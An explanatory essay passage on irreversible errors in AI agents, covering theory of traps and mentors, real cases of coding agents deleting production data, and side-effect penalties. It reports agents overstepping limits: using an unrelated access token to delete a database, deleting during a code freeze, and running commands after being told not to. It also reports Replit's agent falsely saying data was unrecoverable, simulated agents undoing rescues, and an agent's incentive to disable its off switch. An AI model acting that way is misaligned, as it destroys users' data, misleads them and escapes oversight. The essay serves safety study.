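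Avoiding both actions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third action keeps the agent in the starting state with a reward of 0.5. An agent that always takes it never enters Hell, but it earns 0.5 less at every step than it would in Heaven, so its average regret doesn't shrink.

### Two meanings of ergodicity

Researchers often exclude traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic. In one of the term's two senses, used by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, this means that the agent can get from every state to every other with probability 1, given a suitable policy. Such a world has no real danger, because the agent can recover from anything.

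In the other sense, used in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a reward process is ergodic if one agent's average reward over a very long time equals the average over very many agents at a single moment. Rewards in the Heaven or Hell problem are not ergodic in this sense. If a thousand agents choose at random, about half earn 1 forever and the rest earn 0 forever. The average across agents at each later step is therefore about 0.5, but each agent's long-run average is either 1 or 0.

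The two averages can also differ when there is no trap. In an example that Baumann and colleagues discuss, a player starts with 100 and repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The expected factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the bet looks good. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are below 100.

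Over a long run, about half the tosses come up heads, so wealth typically changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150, while a player with exactly 50 heads has about 0.52. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. Expected wealth is high because a very few players become extremely rich.

The loss comes from staking everything each round. A player who stakes only a quarter of her wealth gains 12.5% or loses 10%, and her wealth typically grows by about 0.6% per round, although her expected wealth grows more slowly than if she staked everything. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment in which proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, chose the stakes. Its policies did better than staking everything but still typically lost money.

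Averages can mislead in a different way when a trap is present. Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns 90 points per trip on a direct route through a crowd and 80 on a longer, safe route. On each direct trip, there is a 1% chance that somebody in the crowd destroys the robot. The direct route therefore averages about 89 points per trip, provided the robot is working at the start of each one. If nobody replaces a destroyed robot, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips, and a robot that always takes the direct route makes only 99 successful deliveries on average. Adding up expected rewards over the robot's whole life is enough to correct this mistake, but it doesn't help in the coin game, where staking everything maximizes expected wealth over any number of rounds.

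### Guarantees that assume recovery

Because of the Heaven or Hell problem, every useful guarantee about learning needs further assumptions about the world or the agent. Most published guarantees rely on some form of the assumption that the agent can recover from any error.

One such assumption is that the agent periodically returns to its starting state. This is easy to arrange in a computer game, but with a physical robot it often means that a person puts things back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot retrieve it. A theory that assumes resets leaves out the work they require and the possibility that nobody can do it.

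Other guarantees assume that the process is communicating. In such a process, an agent that makes an error loses reward only while it finds its way back. Over a long enough run this loss becomes negligible, so the agent can try everything.

A less obvious way to assume recovery is to measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached, comparing its performance with the best any policy could do from there. In Hell all policies do equally well, so an agent that has entered it counts as optimal at every later step. Measured against an agent that went to Heaven, however, its regret is T − 1.

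Plaut and colleagues argue that such assumptions are unsuitable for high-stakes uses of AI, since good driving after a crash does not make up for the crash. They are reasonable in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, but relying on the same guarantee outside it is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with assuming the wrong kind of random noise, which often makes an algorithm only slightly worse. An algorithm that assumes recovery may fail completely, because it does not account for the errors that matter most.

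Some researchers instead tell the agent in advance which actions cause catastrophe, or give it a policy they know is safe. This works for dangers that designers can list, but it does not protect an attribute missing from the objective, because designers who omitted it there will probably omit it from the list of dangers too.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues studied agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that they eventually perform as well as possible from the position they have reached. This is a weaker requirement than low regret, since even an agent in a trap meets it. But it has to hold in every computable environment, which roughly means every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. They prove that any event such an agent could cause, including its own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or eventually become impossible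 for the agent to cause.

The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button 20 times with poor results and will never press it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but there the 21st press brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent would never find this out, so it would not become optimal in that world, which contradicts the guarantee. It therefore has to press the button again, and the same reasoning applies after every further press.

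If some course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The agent can avoid near-certain destruction only if it loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to come to harm.

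They also assume that no course of action brings almost the highest possible reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. For the three asymptotically optimal agents they review in detail, the result holds even without this assumption.

The theorem gives no date for the agent's destruction, which could be very far off. It also depends on an extreme requirement, since few designers need a system to do well in a world where pressing a button for the 21st time opens paradise. Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong thing to ask for in a dangerous world, not that all learning agents are doomed. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something.

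An agent that weighs the odds can make the same decision. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing before some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will falls below 1%, and another try is no longer worth giving up the safe 0.5. An agent that stops there may miss a permanent gain, but it also stops taking risks for very unlikely rewards.

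Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the chance of handing over falls to zero over time, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which imposed a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps. It earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

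Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but it may still enter a trap when acting on its own mistaken beliefs. Its guarantee concerns how well it performs from whatever state it ends up in, so the guarantee does not rule out an early disaster.

### Asking for help before acting

Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the lasting effects of the agent's errors count against it. At each step, the agent sees its state and decides whether to ask a mentor, who shows what they would do there. It never observes rewards. There may be infinitely many states, some errors may be permanent, and nobody resets the agent. The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start in the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. If the mentor would go to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

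The agent's average regret per step must shrink to zero, and so must the share of steps on which it asks for help. An agent that always asked for help would have no regret, but it would never become independent.

In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) treated the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding it. They showed that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can do arbitrarily badly, because advice about one state may give it no information about the next.

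The extra assumption that makes both results possible is local generalization, which says that advice about one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Formally,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, π(s) is what the mentor would do in s, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states, and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and the states are 0.02 apart, following the mentor's advice for s′ while in s adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe. A doctor makes a similar assumption when she treats a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3 mm one. If the danger jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the description of the states put the two spots far apart.

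The proof begins with an easier problem and extends its solution in three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions.

In the easier problem, the agent predicts the mentor's action in each state and always learns the right answer afterwards. Under standard assumptions, known algorithms make very few mistakes over T steps, with the number growing roughly as the logarithm of T. The first reduction saves the mentor's time by having the agent ask on only about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learn from those. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by about T/k.

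The second reduction handles mistakes that could cause a catastrophe. The agent acts on a prediction only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a recorded state no more than ε away. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Each mistake it still makes adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe, so R mistakes add at most LεR. Plaut and colleagues choose k and ε so that this bound shrinks to zero as T grows.

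The third reduction extends the result to Markov decision processes without changing the algorithm. If an error sends the agent into the wrong part of the world, the agent loses at most the reward from every step, which totals T. Regret is therefore at most T times the bound on these errors, plus the reward lost to ordinary mistakes. Since the bound shrinks as T grows, regret grows more slowly than T.

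The final bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table shows the resulting bound on the number of questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a run of one million | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
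| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million steps |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |

The length of run needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the agent has to ask about enough states to have one near every place it might go. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may need to ask much less often in practice. The slow rate doesn't seem to be due to irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko, for agents that can recover from any error, has the same exponent in its regret bound. Starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

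Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how far a new state is from familiar ones, but reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. It also has to observe its state completely and know which policies the mentor might be following.

The most important requirement is a mentor who would avoid the trap. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor would go to Hell, the agent can follow without incurring any regret. In most cases, the mentor therefore has to recognize the danger before anyone has experienced it. For example, an agent managing land in the Sierra de Manantlán in 1976 might have asked an agricultural adviser whether to clear the slopes where the wild corn grew. The adviser, who had never heard of the plant, would probably have said yes. The agent would then have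 cleared the slopes and incurred no regret relative to its mentor.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor can avoid some dangers without recognizing them, by never doing anything strange enough to cause them. This is a reason to let the mentor choose actions rather than only veto the agent's. Letting the mentor choose helps with long, unfamiliar sequences of actions that no person would attempt, but not with ordinary actions such as clearing land.

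### The mean trap

An agent can also enter a trap that appears in its own data if it summarizes the data badly. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, November 2026) described this problem in robots and simulated agents that plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts an action's outcome.

In their example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 moves by crossing a patch of ice or in 20 by going around it. If it crosses, it has a 50% chance of falling through and staying stuck until the episode ends at move 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 moves on average, so the detour is better. But designers often train world models to minimize squared error, and predicting the average of the possible outcomes minimizes it. Here the average lies somewhere between crossing safely and falling, so the prediction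 does not show a fall. Like the average reward of 0.5 in Heaven or Hell, this average outcome never happens to any agent.

Chowdhury and colleagues call this the mean trap and prove that a planner cannot avoid it by searching harder. They compare two worlds with the same average predictions. In one the ice is safe, and in the other the agent falls through with probability p. Let L be the length of the episode and T the number of moves a safe crossing takes. If a planner is given only the averages, its expected losses in the two worlds add up to at least p(L − T)/2 moves, rounded down.

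With the numbers above, the bound is 10 moves. In the safe world the detour wastes 10 moves, and in the dangerous world crossing wastes 10 on average. The planner has the same information in both, so it crosses with the same probability q. Its expected losses are 10(1 − q) and 10q, which add up to 10. The argument is the same as for Heaven or Hell, but this problem is easier to solve because the data contained evidence of the danger before averaging removed it.

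The CoLaP planner samples eight possible futures for each plan instead of using one average. It scores each future by how long the agent would take to reach the goal. Because no recorded episode shows an agent getting out of the water, it learns that getting in takes one move and getting out is impossible. It can also plan to look before choosing a route.

Across nine simulated tasks, CoLaP succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the world model's original planner. On the main ice task, the rates were 99.5% and 75%. To check whether extra computation explained the gain, Chowdhury and colleagues gave a planner that predicts a single future about 20 times as many candidate plans on four tasks. Its average success rose only from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP reached 81.4%. In recorded moments just before a fall, the single prediction typically showed no fall.

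CoLaP succeeded only 13.5% and 0.5% of the time on two of the three tasks that involved moving objects. The planner that predicts a single future failed most attempts at these tasks even without the hazard, so a better estimate of the risk could not help much.

Planning to gather information before acting helps only if a warning comes before the irreversible outcome. In one task, one of two doors was locked and a switch showed which one. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, this kind of planning raised the success rate from 59% to 87%. It made no difference in the ice task, where the agent gets no warning before it falls.

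CoLaP learned about these dangers from episodes in which agents had already come to harm. In the data for one task, a robot arm broke in 21.6% of episodes. Breaking an arm in simulation does no real damage, and the method could be very useful where a simulator is accurate or similar losses have already happened elsewhere. It offers much less protection against a loss that has never happened and that no simulator includes.

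### What a new objective can change inside a trap

An objective affects the world only through the actions an agent chooses. The gain from revising it in a state s is therefore

G(s) = V(s, best available policy) − V(s, old policy)

where V is the expected total reward under the revised objective. In Hell, every action leads to the same future, so every policy has the same value and G is zero. This is true of any objective that scores what happens in the world, including the true objective. People could write one that gives Hell a reward of 1, and the agent's score would rise without any change in its situation.

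Many traps leave the agent some choices, so revising its objective can still do a lot of good. For example, on the ten plots with the ratchet, an agent at (9, 1) with the true objective would still save the last plot of woodland, whereas at (10, 0) the land stays as it is under every objective.

What one agent learns in a trap can help others that have not yet chosen. If a thousand agents face identical copies of the Heaven or Hell problem, one can go first and report what it found, and the other 999 can then all reach Heaven. Developers can use the correction loop this way by releasing a system to a few users first. Having one agent go first doesn't help if all thousand must choose at once, or if they share one world and the first agent's choice settles the outcome for everyone, as when it clears the only slopes where a species grows. In those cases, protection has to come before the choice,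 from a mentor, a better prediction or a penalty for actions that cut off states the agent could otherwise reach.

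## Files and databases deleted by AI agents

AI agents that write software can run the same commands as the people they work for, including commands that delete data. Whether a deletion is final usually depends on whether a copy exists elsewhere, such as in a backup, and the command itself doesn't show this. Unlike the learner in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent at a computer can often check what a command will do before running it, though in the best-known case, from April 2026, the agent apparently did not.

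### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch (a problem with login details) and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

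To do that, it needed an access token, a string of characters that programs use as a key. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring anyone to confirm it. Nine seconds later, the production database, which customers relied on, was gone, along with the backups in the same volume.

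The agent was working under written rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. One prohibited guessing. Another, as the agent later quoted it, prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, not with Git, so the quoted wording did not strictly cover the deletion. A human employee would still have understood the rule's purpose, and the rule against guessing was not limited to Git.

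The staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the nine seconds and the rules all come from Crane's account. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* describes him later showing his rules file, the token and the session log on screen, though ServiceNow sells software for controlling AI agents and has an interest in the story. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms the part the company could see, that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

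The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had acted, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and sometimes to please the user. The guess is a plausible cause of the deletion, but the agent's statement cannot establish that it was the cause.

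By both accounts, a token made for managing domains could destroy a database, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious.

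### What Railway recovered, and when

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane's post, published on Saturday, places it on the previous afternoon and calls April 23 the day before the incident. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, correctly dates the post to April 25 but calls Sunday the day after the incident.

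On Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. People arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

On Sunday, April 26, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) dates his announcement April 27, probably because of a time zone difference. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data back within 30 minutes of finding out about the deletion. Cooper also said 30 minutes, but counted from when he and Crane connected.

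The 30 minutes came after a wait of nearly two days. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and his Saturday post already quotes a reply from Cooper, so most of the delay seems to have come before the repair began.

Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as a data centre failure, even for customers who have not set up backups. He adds that the agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Crane had good reason to think the loss was permanent, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He could not have restored the data without Railway.

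People still lost their Saturday despite the recovery, but that loss is small compared with three months of records. Early accounts of the incident also remain in circulation despite the correction. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery.

### Replit's mistaken warning

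In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted investor Jason Lemkin's production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

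The agent was therefore wrong to delete the database and wrong about whether the data could be recovered. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from an empty database, he would have lost recoverable data.

### Three losses from the autumn of 2026

In September, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the developer's explanation. He had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a working copy of the project. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

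The script logged 55,550 deleted files, or about 540 a second. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. The developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

Of the three losses, this one is the most likely to be permanent. The developer admitted that he had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and nobody has reported a recovery. However, the only source is his own account in a Reddit post, which no longer exists, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. An older copy or recovery software might have saved some of the files.

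The October case probably did not involve an AI agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, from its production company's server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) traces the claim to unnamed sources, who thought the edit was beyond recovery. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its investigation is better evidence than an anonymous claim.

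The edit seems to be gone, but the raw footage survived. Editors are cutting the series again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027. This is a functional restoration because the new edit will serve the same purpose for viewers.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus when he asked it to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were recovered through Dropbox, which stores copies of files online.

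All these cases reached the news because they looked disastrous, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete things by mistake. But they show that first reports of permanent loss are unreliable. Crane, Replit's agent and Aftonbladet's sources all described a loss as more permanent than it was.

### What makes a deletion final

Railway's customers have deleted data, or nearly deleted it, in several ways, with very different results. The table assumes that the customer had no usable backup of their own.

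| Route | When the deletion takes effect | What the customer can get back |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's dashboard | After 48 hours | Everything, by cancelling in time |
| A direct request, before Railway changed its system in April 2026 | Immediately | In PocketOS's case everything, from a copy that Railway held |
| Railway's own AI agent | When the user approves the change | Everything, because the user can discard the change first |
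| A command inside the database | Immediately | Nothing from Railway |

The third route produced a false alarm in May 2026. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, reported that the company's agent had erased a volume for which the user had no backup. The forum's automated reply pointed out that his screenshots showed the change as discarded, so Railway had never applied it. The agent had proposed much the same action as the one at PocketOS, but here it only added the change to a pending list.

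Railway customer docrocket-mad lost data by the fourth route and, having read about PocketOS, expected the same recovery. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* reports that a command run inside the database deleted an active business's bookings, customer details and financial records. The customer did not blame an AI agent. The reply marked as the solution explained that Railway could restore a deleted volume, but this volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The customer was still trying to rebuild the data from the database's internal log when the thread closed.

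Whether a deletion can be reversed therefore depends as much on the surrounding setup as on the command. A copy has to exist somewhere that the command and the agent's permissions cannot reach. PocketOS's ordinary backups did not meet this condition because they were in the volume that the agent deleted. Neither did the Git history of the developer with the 48,218 files, which was in the folder that the script erased.

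The copy also has to last until somebody notices the loss. Railway's *Backups* lists how long the company keeps scheduled copies. The last copy before a deletion may be as much as one interval old, which shortens the time left to notice the loss. The last two columns of the table are based on this and assume that the copies survive the deletion.

| Schedule | How long Railway keeps each copy | Most work that could be missing | Shortest time people may have to notice |
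|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Every 7 days | 27 days | 7 days | 20 days |
| Every 30 days | 89 days | 30 days | 59 days |

Daily copies help with a loss like Crane's, which he discovered at once, but they would not help a company that took three weeks to discover that an agent had deleted some old invoices. The 48-hour window in the dashboard is even shorter. If somebody deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and a colleague notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the window has closed.

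An agent could look up some of this before deleting anything. The agent at PocketOS could have checked which environments used the volume and read the warning about backups. It could hardly have known about Railway's disaster backups, since Crane didn't know about them either. Given the information available, the agent should have treated the deletion as final.

### Rules added after a deletion

Railway revised its system within days. It now waits 48 hours before deleting any volume, even when the deletion arrives as a direct request, and it also delays deleting backups. If another agent sends the same request as PocketOS's agent, the owner can cancel it. These changes came too late to help PocketOS, which recovered its records from a copy Railway had made before the incident.

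The revision also protects the next customer only if the next accident happens in the same way. Some weeks later, docrocket-mad's data disappeared in a way that the new delay did not cover. Similarly, a new rule that Claude Code must never follow a junction could protect only the developer's next project.

Written rules may also fail when they are in place beforehand, as they were at PocketOS. Crane cites another Cursor user who told the agent to run nothing. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The PocketOS model failed in at least one respect, because it guessed when its instructions forbade guessing, although ServiceNow concludes that the surrounding system was to blame and the model did not fail. ServiceNow is right, however, that a token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the agent whatever it guessed.

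Unlike a rule, a copy can protect data from an accident that nobody foresaw. Railway made its disaster backups for fires and broken hardware, and they worked just as well against an AI agent. Baude's files were in Dropbox before he asked Claude to renumber anything. A backup of a whole disk also covers some unmentioned attributes, because it preserves files that its owner would have forgotten to list for protection.

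Backups can fail too, as TV4 found, and people often learn this only when they need one. Testing backups takes time, as does limiting each access token to the permissions it needs. Designers can also rank an agent's actions by how hard they are to undo and require approval for the hardest.

### Disclosures, payments and messages

Backups protect against data loss but not against exposure. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user data for two hours. Ending the exposure prevented further access, but anyone who had already copied the data would still have it.

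If the agent at PocketOS had used its token to publish the customer records, Railway's off-site copy would not have helped. An owner can restore deleted data if a copy remains, but can't take back published copies that are out of reach. People can sometimes make leaked information worthless, for instance by changing a password. They can't do this with a medical history, or with a home address unless they move.

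A mistaken payment can be fully reversed if the recipient or a bank agrees to return the money, but either may refuse, and the recipient may already have spent it. A message is harder to reverse because, even if the sender apologizes or sends a correction, the recipient has still read the first version and may have acted on it.

Delaying payments and messages can give some of the protection that a backup copy gives data. If an email program holds each message for a minute before sending it, the user can cancel it in that time, much as Railway's customers can now cancel a deletion. But somebody has to spot the mistake within that minute, and when an agent sends hundreds of messages, there may not be enough time for anyone to read them.

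Extra backups protect against deletion but can make disclosure more likely, because each one is another copy of the customer records that an agent with a stray token might expose. A company that responds to the PocketOS incident by adding backups in more places therefore has to restrict who can read them as well as who can delete them.

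## Designing agents that favour actions they can undo

Backups and narrow access tokens protect data from an agent without changing what the agent tries to do. Designers can also make the agent itself prefer actions that keep its options open. One method adds a penalty to the agent's objective, and another checks each action before the agent carries it out. Both are meant to keep more outcomes achievable in case the agent is later given a better objective.

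### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much that departure counts.

The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting from s back to s′, but this fails when an agent must cross a grid to a goal and a box blocks its way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. The longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so both get the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. This measure also gives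 the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either makes the starting state unreachable.

Relative reachability instead measures how much of the world the agent has cut off:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s with certainty and 0 if it never can. In a discounted version, states that take longer to reach count for less. The formula averages the losses over every state x and ignores any gains.

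Suppose the puzzle has 100 states, all reachable at the baseline. Pushing the box to the right leaves 90 of them reachable, and pushing it into the corner leaves 20, so the penalties are 0.1β and 0.8β. If the longer route loses the agent two extra points for moves, the agent takes it whenever 0.7β is more than 2, that is, whenever β is above about 2.9. These numbers are invented, but in the experiments agents with this penalty did take the longer route, while agents with the simpler penalty did not.

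A penalty also allows damage that the task requires. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid omelettes however much people wanted them. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the agent still won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds. The drawback is that an agent will cause any irreversible damage if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

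### Choosing the baseline

The agent also needs a baseline, and each obvious choice can encourage bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What it may do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stop other people's irreversible actions |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undo the good it has just done |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | Cause harm that appears later |

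Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so agents with the relative reachability penalty took it off the belt, although their task did not involve it.

The inaction baseline removes this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But when the task is to prevent a loss, this baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break.

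With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each action once, when it takes it, so it has no reason to reverse a rescue. However, if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the breakage adds no penalty. To account for such delayed effects, the agent has to predict, when it acts, what would happen if it did nothing more.

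An agent that looks only a short way ahead misses slow losses. Clearing part of the birds' woodland caused them to die out over 135 years, but replanting at any time in the first 75 could have saved them. An agent that looked nine years ahead would find that the birds could still be saved, and might barely penalise itself for the clearing.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would not count as harm when compared with inaction.

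### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe correcting an agent's reward as a repeated game between the designers and the agent. They write that "correction is futile" if an irreversible change prevents the agent from pursuing the corrected reward.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The penalty for action a in state s is

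Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could then expect to earn if it pursued auxiliary goal i. The agent divides this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the task reward.

The main difference from relative reachability is that this penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. People might welcome a more capable agent, but penalizing increases can discourage it from resisting shutdown. If the agent foresees that someone is about to switch it off, disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not count that increase. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing increases may also make it harder for the agent to bring about changes people want.

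Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five small grids, which tested whether the agent would trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off switch, return a rescued vase to danger, or interfere with a moving pallet. Their planning agent achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability did so in three, failing with the switch and the vase. The researchers attribute these failures to its inaction baseline and to its ignoring increases in reachability, and they expect it would pass all five tests if it used their choices on both points.

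The auxiliary goals were random and included no information about crates or vases, but as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. Trapping a crate interferes with many goals, so a small random set is likely to include some of them.

The ten plots of land show how the two penalties can differ. With the ratchet, a system that has b plots of woodland left can still reach every split with b or fewer. Clearing a plot removes one of the 11 possible splits, so the relative reachability penalty is β/11 each time, however many plots of woodland remain. If the system gets a reward of 1 for each plot it clears, it clears everything when β is below 11 and nothing when β is above 11, so no β makes it stop at the best split, (5, 5).

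Suppose the system has a very large number of auxiliary goals, each assigning a random value between 0 and 1 to every split, and is patient enough that only the best split it can still reach matters. With n splits available, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so losing one of nine matters little compared with losing one of two. The penalty for clearing a plot is λ/(b + 1)², which is about 0.012λ for the first plot and 0.25λ for the last. With λ = 40, the system stops at (5, 5).

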